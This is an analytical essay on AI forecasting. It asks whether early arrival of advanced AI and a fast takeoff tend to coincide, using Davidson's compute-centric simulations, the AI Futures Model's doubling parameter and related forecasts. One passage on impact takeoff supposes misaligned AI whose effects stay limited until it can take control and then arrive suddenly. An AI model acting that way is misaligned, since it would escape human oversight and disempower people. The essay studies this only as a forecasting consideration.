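# Planning for worlds where early arrival of advanced AI and fast takeoff coincide

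## Why early arrival and fast takeoff together leave the least time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Planning for it involves forecasting two periods. A timeline runs from now until AI reaches a stated milestone, which may be AGI or something less capable. Takeoff runs from when AI could automate a modest share of cognitive work to when it could automate all of it. Forecasters disagree widely about both, and a short timeline does not by itself imply a short takeoff.

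If advanced AI arrives soon and takeoff is fast, governments, companies and researchers have few years to prepare and little time to respond once takeoff begins. Early arrival and fast takeoff may well coincide, because if AGI takes less computation to train than expected, developers reach it sooner and also have a smaller gap to cross between partial and full automation. Planners who treat the two as independent would then underestimate how likely they are to happen together.

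### What AI can do and what it changes

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a typical timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of this forecasting group, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and the median is the date by which he thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group slightly shortened its timelines but lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs, because its model now includes the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from a better algorithm. A single revision can thus make early arrival more likely and fast takeoff less likely. Both forecasts assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows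 it.

Here "fast" always refers to calendar time. As *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out, people often use "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one, without sudden jumps, but a smooth takeoff can still be over quickly. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, who studied the subject for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if progress is entirely continuous.

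Davidson also distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in its effects on the world. His milestones concern tasks that AI could "readily" automate, meaning that a firm could automate them at a profit with less than a year of engineering and reorganizing, whether or not any firm has done so. On Open Philanthropy's page for the full report, he adds that there must be enough computing capacity to run AI in place of every human who does those tasks.

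Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. He guessed that actual use in the economy would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues the goals its developers intended. Use would lag because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, workers and organizations facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over decisions even to systems that have earned trust. If AI is misaligned, he expected its effects to take off faster than its capabilities, because human caution would limit the effects until the systems were able to take control, and the effects would then come very suddenly.

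Someone who watches output and employment could see modest change while most of the takeoff in capabilities happens inside a few companies. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI adds less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before some AI system could disempower humanity, though he called this estimate especially shaky. He equated that sum with automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks. He expected laboratories to use new capabilities in AI research soon after developing them, since they face fewer obstacles in changing their own work.

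### Time before takeoff and time during it

Preparation time is the time before takeoff begins, and adjustment time is the time during takeoff to notice what is happening and respond. More of one can partly make up for less of the other. Suppose a government wants safety tests for the most capable systems. If it has ten years before a one-year takeoff, it can pass a law, train inspectors and rehearse before takeoff starts. If it has only two years before an eight-year takeoff, it can begin with a crude rule, see where the rule fails and amend it. If it has two years before a one-year takeoff, it can still pass the crude rule but may have no time to amend it.

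Time before takeoff and time during it suit different work. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, though its two writers did not fully accept the case they made. During takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Regulators tend to respond to technology that already exists, and the public learns to live with AI by using it. On this view, it can make sense to accept an earlier AGI in exchange for a longer takeoff. The post grants that a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, if that were possible.

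Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI-driven change will raise problems, such as the legal rights of digital beings, far faster than human institutions were designed to handle. There would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, so people would have to do much of the work beforehand.

These positions are compatible. If time to adjust during takeoff is more useful than time to prepare beforehand, losing it to a fast takeoff is a heavy loss, and only preparation is left. Preparation can't fully make up for that loss, because people must guess what the systems will be like, and some of their guesses will be wrong. Preparation is still needed when takeoff is long, because some measures take years to put in place even after the danger is clear, and by then more companies and states may have a stake in continuing development.

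For any given AGI date, preparation time before takeoff and adjustment time during it add up to the same total. If AGI comes in 2036, a one-year takeoff leaves until 2035 to prepare, while a six-year takeoff leaves only until 2030. Defining early arrival by the AGI date therefore creates part of the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, because for a fixed starting point, a shorter takeoff brings AGI sooner without reducing preparation time. Whether short preparation time and short adjustment time tend to coincide depends on whether takeoff is shorter in worlds where it *begins* soon.

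### Where takeoff starts and ends

Authors who give odds on "takeoff" often measure different periods. In the classic definition, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff is the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. A three-year takeoff, which many planners today would find alarmingly short, is only moderate on this scale.

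Davidson's span ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. It runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He treats the step from AGI to superintelligence separately, and thought it would probably take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers parts of both spans, starting from the Automated Coder and running through the full automation of AI research to superintelligence. Its endpoint is an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The odds below are Davidson's from 2023, which assume that AGI arrives by 2100, and those of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project from December 2025.

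| Span | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the world economy (Davidson) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research and development (Davidson) | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence (Lifland) | 30% | 60% | not given |

The first two rows both come from Davidson on the same day and describe the same expected course of events. He expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research and speeding up its own improvement. Measuring from the economic milestone therefore starts later and gives a shorter takeoff. The third row is close to the first partly by chance, since the two spans have different start and end points.

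In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure how fast physical technology advances after AI has automated the intellectual side of science. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI that automates its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires machines to take over the physical work of making chips and the rest of AI's supply chain, and the same transformation takes some years. Many skeptics expect no takeoff at all. All three camps can agree on the date of AGI, and Cotra thinks much of the remaining dispute about risk comes from their disagreement about how fast technology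 will advance afterwards.

Cotra also notes that definitions can hide a link between early arrival and fast takeoff. People with the shortest timelines, a year or two, often have a mild version of "AGI" in mind. That milestone is easier to reach but further from superintelligence, so their forecasts look early and slow because of the definition they chose. Dating arrival by AGI causes the opposite distortion.

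Evidence that early arrival goes with fast takeoff over one span does not carry over to another, because different factors determine how long each takes. The time from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating 100% depends heavily on how much harder full automation is than partial automation. If AGI is easy, that difference cannot be very large. In the AI Futures Project's model, the later stages depend on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, compared with how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Progress in physical technology may depend on factories and on laboratory work that cannot be rushed. A world could go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in one year and then need ten more years to build the machines its AI has designed. That takeoff would be fast by Davidson's measure but could be slow by Cotra's. Cotra suspects that slower takeoff goes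 with a later date for automated science, but mentions this only in a footnote and does not work it out.

### What a link does to the odds

Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a statement of OpenAI's strategy, described a two-by-two matrix of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and said that many at the company thought short timelines with slow takeoff the safest combination. The table below gives a probability for each of the four combinations, using invented numbers to show the arithmetic. "Early" means that takeoff begins soon, and early arrival and fast takeoff each have a 40% chance. In each box, the first figure assumes that the two are independent, and the second assumes that 70% of early worlds have a fast takeoff.

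| Invented numbers | Fast takeoff (40%) | Slow takeoff (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival (40%)** | 16% → 28% | 24% → 12% |
| **Late arrival (60%)** | 24% → 12% | 36% → 48% |

If early arrival and fast takeoff are independent, the chance of both is 40% of 40%, or 16%. With the link, it is 70% of 40%, or 28%. The row and column totals must stay the same, so early-and-slow and late-and-fast each fall from 24% to 12%, and late-and-slow rises from 36% to 48%.

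So the link makes the worst corner and the most forgiving corner each 12 points more likely. The mixed boxes, in which having more of one kind of time makes up for a shortage of the other, shrink from 48% of the total to 24%. The overall chances of an early start and of a fast takeoff stay the same, so a planner who looked at each forecast separately would see no difference. But evidence about one is now also evidence about the other. Someone who became convinced that takeoff was about to begin should raise the chance of a fast one from 40% to 70%, and someone convinced that it was far off should lower that chance to 20%.

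Early arrival could also make fast takeoff less likely. Altman argued that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely because they leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could suddenly use once their methods caught up. If only 20% of early worlds were fast, early-and-fast would drop to 8% and late-and-slow to 28%, and the two mixed boxes would total 64%. Even Davidson, who concludes that easier AGI means faster takeoff, finds an opposite effect when holding the difficulty of AGI fixed. Both the direction and the size of the link therefore need to be established from evidence.

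Money, skilled people and political attention are limited, and much of the work takes years to produce results. Planners have to decide how much of these resources to put now into measures that would be ready if takeoff began soon and lasted a few years or less. The link between arrival date and takeoff speed makes that case more likely, but it also makes it more likely that there will be plenty of time.

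## Growth simulations: how a low compute requirement shortens both spans

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a 2023 economic simulation of AI development, gives a detailed argument for expecting early arrival and fast takeoff to coincide. He expresses the difficulty of AGI as the amount of computation it requires and simulates how quickly companies reach that amount. The simulation produces a date for full automation and a length for takeoff, defined as the time between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. Both depend on the difficulty of AGI, so a planner can see how each changes if AGI turns out to be easier than expected.

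### From computation to calendar time

Davidson assumes that experts in 2020 could have designed a training run that produced AGI with the algorithms of the time, if they had had enough computation and two to five years to experiment with it. The compute requirement is the amount of computation they would have needed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic. Davidson's median guess was 10³⁶ FLOP, based on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computation needed by comparison with the human brain. The largest training run he cited had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

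Better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Davidson treats them as a multiplier on physical computation, so one operation with later algorithms might be worth ten with those of 2020. He calls the product effective compute. For the largest training run at any time:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms, chips and spending each become twice as good or as large, effective compute rises eightfold.

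The length of takeoff depends on how many times more effective compute AGI needs than AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks. This ratio is the effective compute gap, which Davidson counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. His best guess was four orders, meaning 10,000 times as much, and he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. Then:

takeoff time ≈ gap ÷ average speed of crossing it

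The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, as Davidson acknowledges in his report for Open Philanthropy. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human brains suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with roughly five more IQ points, so extrapolating to a brain ten times larger gives about 120 points, which he thought enough to cross the gap. That corresponds to one or two orders of magnitude of training, depending on how one converts brain size into compute. The gap may also be small because it is hard to automate part of a job without reorganizing the rest, so AI that can usefully do a fifth of the work may be only slightly less capable than AI that can do all of it. But the hardest tasks might require training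 on problems that take months instead of seconds, which would put the gap above five orders of magnitude.

### Why easier AGI means a shorter takeoff

If AGI requires little compute, the gap between that requirement and the compute needed for AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks can't be large. Davidson judged that 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run he cited, would not be enough to reach the 20% level. If AGI needs 10³⁶, the gap is therefore less than nine orders of magnitude, so his entire range of one to eight remains possible. If AGI needs only 10³¹, the gap is less than four orders of magnitude, which rules out values from four to eight.

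This limit matters only if the gap might otherwise be large. Someone who thinks that AI capable of 20% of tasks is always within a factor of 100 of AGI should expect the same gap at either requirement. Someone who thinks the gap is at least six orders of magnitude must conclude that the requirement is above 10³³, and so should doubt that AGI is easy. Davidson includes this reply, that evidence of a wide gap can count against a low requirement, in his own best case for slow takeoff.

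If AGI is easy, takeoff also starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips. A developer can then expand its training runs quickly by taking a larger share, without waiting for better chips or new factories. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but that only one or two orders of magnitude of growth would remain by 2030. If AGI is hard, most of this growth will have happened before takeoff begins.

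He illustrated both effects with a simple calculation that leaves out AI's help with research. Effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share of chips is rising, and by about 0.4 once the share stops rising. If the share can rise tenfold, a gap of four orders takes about eight years to cross and a gap of two orders takes two to three. Halving the gap cuts the time by about two thirds because growth slows partway through the longer gap, but not until after the shorter one has been crossed.

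The table below applies the same two growth rates to other cases, rounded to whole years.

| Possible rise in the share of chips once takeoff starts | Gap of 2 orders | Gap of 4 orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 years |
| Tenfold | 3 years | 8 years |
| Hundredfold | 3 years | 6 years |

Narrowing the gap has the larger effect here, but having spare chips also matters. Takeoff lasts ten years in a world with a wide gap and no spare chips, compared with three years in a world with a narrow gap and plenty of spare chips.

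### What AI adds to its own development

AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest of takeoff. Suppose AI automates half of all research tasks. People can then put twice the effort into the other half, which doubles output. Developers can also run many more AI workers on the automated half than the number of people who used to do it, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Davidson guessed that these extra workers could raise output by at most another factor of four. In his formula, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)³. That is about 1.25 to 2 times at 20% automation, and 4 to 64 times at 75%.

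He illustrates the effect on takeoff with a simplified model. Let *r* be the fraction of the distance to AGI that remains, falling from 1 to 0. Without help from AI, *r* falls at a constant speed of 1, so the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. If AI's help raises the speed to 1/*r*, the last 80% takes 0.8²/2, or 0.32 units. This makes takeoff 2.5 times shorter, which roughly matches the full simulation.

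With his best-guess inputs, Davidson found that realistic delays in research and investment lengthened the eight-year takeoff to about twelve years, and AI's contribution then cut it to about five. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that by the time AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, it will have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and will be making AI research progress about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

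### What the simulations gave

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. Some draws implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. He rejected those and redrew every input except the compute requirement. Combinations of a low requirement and a wide gap tended to fail this test, so the median gap fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. He then repeated this with a lower range of requirements, centered on 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

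| 2023 simulations: 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2030, 2043, 2100 or later | 2027, 2034, 2055 |
| Takeoff in the whole economy (years) | 0.8, 2.9, 12.5 | 0.5, 1.7, 6.1 |
| Takeoff in AI research and development (years) | 1.6, 4.3, 14.6 | 1.7, 3.7, 9.1 |

Lowering the requirement brought the median date of full automation forward by almost ten years and cut the median economy-wide takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7. Subtracting the medians gives only a rough estimate, but it puts the start of takeoff at about 2040 with the higher requirement and 2032 with the lower one. Takeoff is therefore shorter in the worlds where it begins sooner, so the link between early arrival and fast takeoff is not just a result of dating arrival by AGI. Preparation time shrinks by about eight years and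 adjustment time by a little over one.

The link is much weaker for AI research. The median takeoff time falls only from 4.3 years to 3.7, and the 10th percentile hardly changes. A low compute requirement mainly makes very long takeoffs less likely. A government watching for the moment when AI can do a fifth of AI research would have nearly as long to respond in the typical early world as in the typical late one.

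Davidson also built some of the link into the inputs. He made low requirements tend to go with small gaps, reasoning that if AGI needs a kind of training that takes a great deal of compute, simpler AI could probably automate a fifth of tasks without it. He also made low requirements go with fast growth in investment, because spending can grow more quickly from a low base. He suspected that he had made the correlations among his inputs too strong, which would exaggerate the link. However, the takeoff figures leave out runs in which AGI does not arrive by 2100, which make up at least a tenth of the total at the higher requirement. Those runs probably had unusually slow takeoffs, so including them would probably widen the contrast.

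To get his own odds, he added about ten percentage points to the simulation's chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump suddenly. Otherwise, he made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for practical delays. He did not allow for an unusually large effort to slow down.

| Davidson's own odds, 2023 | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
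| Takeoff under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Takeoff under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Takeoff under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

These odds are for someone who has a given median guess for the compute requirement but is very unsure of the true value. Lowering that guess by five orders of magnitude makes a takeoff under three years considerably more likely, but still leaves a 30% chance of a longer one. Davidson found it hard to get the model to produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

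### When a faster takeoff goes with later AGI

The link between early arrival and fast takeoff reverses if the requirement stays fixed and only the gap varies. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and starts to speed up research from there. If the gap is two orders, AI reaches that level only at 10³⁴ FLOP, so people have to do much more of the work without its help and takeoff starts later, though it is shorter once it starts.

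Davidson found that, with the compute requirement fixed, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years, so takeoff starts about five years later. Planners get about five more years to prepare and two fewer to adjust, a far better position than the early-and-fast case. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work called the link between a smaller gap and later AGI counterintuitive and urged him to point it out wherever it came up.

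Early arrival thus goes with fast takeoff if people are unsure about the requirement, but with slow takeoff if they know the requirement and are unsure about the gap. Davidson was very unsure about both, but ranked the requirement as the more important influence on takeoff speed. The requirement also had the greater effect on dates when he varied the two together. Full automation came in 2038 with a requirement of 10³³ and a gap of three orders of magnitude, in 2044 with 10³⁶ and four orders, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ and six orders.

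If researchers learned fairly precisely how much compute AGI requires, but still knew little about the gap between that and the compute needed to automate a fifth of cognitive work, an early start to takeoff would become a sign of a slow one. Planners who see AI automate that fifth sooner than they expected will therefore need to ask why. All tasks may be easier for AI than people thought, in which case AGI is probably close. Or AI may have automated the first fifth through advantages that don't help much with the rest, such as memorizing vast amounts of information, never tiring, or practicing on tasks with plentiful data and answers that are easy to check. Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of them.

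The exchange of two years for three also assumes that only the gap changes. But an obstacle that slows takeoff might also slow earlier research. For example, a shortage of good training data for difficult tasks could both slow takeoff and delay AGI, even if the compute requirement stayed the same.

### How much weight the model can bear

The size of the gap is one of the most important and least certain inputs. The reviewer argued that Davidson had probably underestimated it, because much of his evidence gives only a minimum, which he averaged as if it were a best estimate. The difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's, or between two people's, shows how much more capacity harder work takes for minds of the same general kind. AI also differs from people in which tasks are hard for it, which adds to the gap. The reviewer thought the largest of the minimums should count most, and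 gave particular weight to evidence that language models would master some tests with about four orders of magnitude less computation than others.

A larger gap would mean slower takeoffs on average, but it could strengthen the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. This is because a ceiling of four orders of magnitude makes a large difference if most plausible gaps are five or six orders, but little if most are two or three.

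Davidson's model also has no input for data or training environments, which affect speed, and it assumes that companies put new AI to work as soon as they have it. Davidson assumed that investors' spending speeds up sharply at a "wake-up", when AI can automate about 6% of the economy's tasks, but he did not model why they spend what they do. Scott Alexander, explaining the model on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Davidson had guessed the wake-up would happen around 2034, which already looked far too late. Alexander also suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date of AGI looks reasonable to them. He worried less about this for the takeoff results, because people had no settled expectation for Davidson to match.

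Alexander changed the inputs in the online version. He could easily move the date of AGI by changing the compute requirement, but he found it harder to prevent progress from accelerating sharply. To do that, he had to assume that extra researchers add almost nothing, or that the tasks AI cannot do hold back nearly everything else. Davidson's full set of conservative values also removed the acceleration. The forecast of a sharp acceleration is therefore less sensitive to the inputs than any particular date, though it still depends on assumptions about research that nobody has tested with millions of AI workers.

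Measuring progress by a single quantity causes another problem. Davidson assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. The reviewer pointed to evidence that the proportion saved by switching to transformers, the design behind today's language models, grew with the size of the run. If this pattern held from 10²⁴ FLOP upward, one such advance would be worth about 18 times more at 10³¹ FLOP than Davidson's method allows, and about 150 times more at 10³⁶. Better algorithms would then help most in the worlds where AGI is hardest, so the dates for easy and hard worlds would be closer together than he simulated. In 2026 AI Futures Project called the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

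New methods could also bring AGI soon and suddenly, which the model cannot represent. The reviewer would not have been shocked if a new prompting method or network design had led to AGI within a few years. Davidson put about a 6% chance on AI making a jump, near human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Such a jump could close even a wide capability gap very quickly, so takeoff could be short whatever the compute requirement.

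None of this shows that easy AGI also shortens the later span, from AGI to superintelligence. Developers can run copies of AGI on the computing power that trained it, so a smaller training run leaves less for running copies. In an example that Alexander quotes, a company trains AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run 100 million AGIs on software research. The same arithmetic at 10²⁸ FLOP gives only 10,000 AGIs, fewer than the 20,000 human researchers in the example. AGI that is easier to train would probably also need less computing power to run, so the true number could be higher. Still, Davidson warned that with a requirement below 10²⁸ FLOP, developers might be unable to run enough AGIs to speed up research much.

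### Newer data and Epoch's GATE model

Davidson's dates are now outdated. According to AI Futures Project, the model originally gave 2040 as the date for AGI with the settings he chose, somewhat earlier than the median of his random runs. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. Runs that use the newer data give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Faster growth links early arrival and fast takeoff even if the difficulty of AGI stays the same. In Davidson's simple calculation, effective compute grew by an average of about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders took eight years. At one order a year, crossing it would take four years, and AI would also reach the start of the gap sooner. But developers who expand their training runs quickly before takeoff use up their room to take a larger share of the world's chips. If growth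 has come mainly from taking a larger share, rather than from better algorithms, which don't use up that room, it could slow just as takeoff begins.

Epoch AI, the research group that programmed Davidson's model, later built its own, described in *GATE* (2025). The first part of the model converts investment into effective compute, the second converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can automate, and the third calculates how automation affects the economy and how much money is then available for more AI. Davidson set the growth of investment by hand, whereas Epoch has a hypothetical planner choose it to maximize people's consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less. Expanding computing equipment or other capital too quickly costs extra. An optional setting makes investors unsure how much computation automation will take and lets them learn from results,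 which Epoch expects to lead to more moderate investment.

AI Futures Project reports that the Epoch model gives AGI in 2034 with its median settings. Updated runs of Davidson's model give a similar date, but the agreement is weak evidence for either model because both base the compute requirement on comparisons with the brain and represent automation by a gap between 20% and 100% of tasks. Epoch lists some of the same weaknesses, including omitting data as an input and reducing all algorithmic progress to one dimension. If comparisons with the brain are misleading, both models will be wrong in the same direction. AI Futures Project now prefers to estimate the requirement from trends in what AI systems can do.

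## Trend-based models and expert forecasts: how strong the link looks in 2026

The AI Futures Project used this trend-based approach in its December 2025 AI Futures Model. Early arrival goes with fast takeoff in this model, as in Davidson's, but part of that link comes from an assumption that one of the model's creators doubts. In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates much earlier after an outside evaluation of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic.

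### Three stages from automated coding to superintelligence

The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder. This stage starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of how long a coding task AI can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The modelers extend this trend and guess how long a task AI must handle before a company could do without human programmers. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for a trend steeper than exponential. They favor the steeper trend because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length, while an exponential trend gives a finite limit at every date. Using an ordinary exponential delays Kokotajlo's model date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

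The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research because its research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Research taste is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder lets a company write experiment code much faster, but running the experiments still takes computing time, so the company soon runs short of chips. This stage is quick if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding, or if its taste then improves fast.

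In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Some simulations go from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, self-improvement stalls, and superintelligence comes only with more computing power. The group also tracks expert-dominating AI, a higher standard than AGI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

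### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

Suppose AI already makes research twice as fast as people alone could. The third stage will be short if each further doubling, to four times and then eight, takes less time than the one before. The modelers use *b* for the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. The table shows how much *b* matters, assuming for illustration that the first doubling takes six months.

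| *b* | Length of five successive doublings (months) | Total for a 32-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4, 12.4 | 45 months |

With *b* at 0.7, even an endless series of doublings would take only 20 months in total, though AI would run into some limit first.

The modelers calculate *b* from three estimates: how much more value the best researchers get from each experiment than average ones do, how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For the improvement in taste, they looked at how fast AI has passed through the range of human ability on other measures. Their median estimate is:

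*b* = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

The fraction is above 1 when ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves. In the median case, each doubling therefore takes 20% longer than the last. The group's previous model, built for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had a *b* of about 0.7. The two models aren't fully comparable because the new one also includes growth in computing power, which makes takeoff faster at any given *b*.

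With Lifland's inputs, *b* is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%, making the latter group at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model. The share below 0.7 rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, because it must be as productive as a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times faster and each had 30 copies.

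An early date thus roughly doubles the chance of very aggressive self-improvement. By the same arithmetic, learning that *b* was below 0.7 would roughly double the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027. But nearly two thirds of the early simulations have a higher *b* than the *AI 2027* model. Because *b* leaves out computing power and the length of the first doubling, 35% is not the chance that takeoff will be shorter than a given number of months.

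### What ties early dates to fast doublings

Part of the link follows from how the model works. If automation greatly speeds up research, it does so both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so the milestone comes sooner and later progress is faster. AI Futures Project also assumed part of the link, by setting the model's inputs so that research taste tends to improve quickly when coding ability does. Davidson similarly paired low compute requirements with small gaps. The rise from 17% to 35% combines the model's mechanism with the assumed correlation, so it partly reflects what the modelers already believed.

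Their assumption is reasonable if the same chips, algorithms and training methods improve both skills. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's August revision, cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, took this as a sign that human-level coding might be close too. However, the test used tasks whose answers people can check, and AI may do much worse on tasks where they can't.

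That difference could be large even within coding. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at some software engineering tasks that would take people years or decades. This applies only to tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and the tasks that AI could complete 90% of the time would be far shorter, more like hours or days. AI could therefore automate coding early by doing very well at checkable work while its research taste lagged, in which case a slow second stage would follow an early Automated Coder. One commenter on AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision held roughly this view, expecting the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did but expert-dominating AI later.

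The overall pace of progress also links arrival dates to takeoff speed, however coding and taste are related. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence takes all of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting later and taking about a year and a half instead of one year. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

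Forecasters can also change their expected arrival date without changing the takeoff speed they expect. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its Automated Coder medians earlier because of faster progress in coding. Its medians for expert-dominating AI moved by a similar amount, about a year and a half, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed. The forecasters mostly took the news to mean less preparation time, with about the same adjustment time.

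People who expect advanced AI earlier don't always expect a faster takeoff. Kokotajlo expects both earlier dates and a faster takeoff than Lifland does. In a comment published by AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed most of their disagreement about takeoff to how quickly AI's research taste will improve. But Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about extreme risks expect AGI very early but expect it to transform the world very slowly. Neither pattern is good evidence about the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, because people also differ in their definitions and general outlook. Planners need to know what a single person should conclude about takeoff speed on learning that AI will arrive early.

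### Why late arrival might bring the fastest takeoff

When the AI Futures Project published the model, Kokotajlo wrote that he was not sure it was right to link short timelines with fast takeoff. Part of him thought that if AI arrives late, takeoff should be extremely fast. By then, there will be vast amounts of computing power, and the first methods to reach the relevant milestones will probably use it inefficiently. AI could make those methods much more efficient, then run the improved versions on all the hardware already available.

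This fits Davidson's arithmetic for the period after AGI, in which a company that needs a larger training run for its first AGI can then run many more copies on the same chips. The extra computing power would also ease the shortage for experiments, which is the main obstacle in the AI Futures Model's second and third stages. But companies would use the chips for research and products while they waited, and researchers who had spent an extra decade on the problem might already have found the easiest savings. Kokotajlo's argument works best if a single missing idea holds AI back for years, so that the extra computing power does little until someone finds the idea.

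Forethought argues that AI is likely to automate the fastest feedback loop first. AI could help improve its own software, design better chips, or build more chips and factories. Better software can spread quickly to existing machines, while new chips have to be manufactured and new factories take years to build. If software improvements can sustain themselves, takeoff can start as soon as AI is good enough at research, and it will be fast because nothing has to wait for construction. If they can't, takeoff won't start until AI can also speed up the slower loops, so it will come later and take longer.

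Both arguments could be right. Takeoff might be fast if software alone is enough to start it soon, slower if it depends on factories, and fast again if a missing idea arrives after decades of investment in chips. Early arrival would then still suggest a fast takeoff, but planners could not assume that a late takeoff would be slow, so even with many years to prepare they would need measures that work in a short one.

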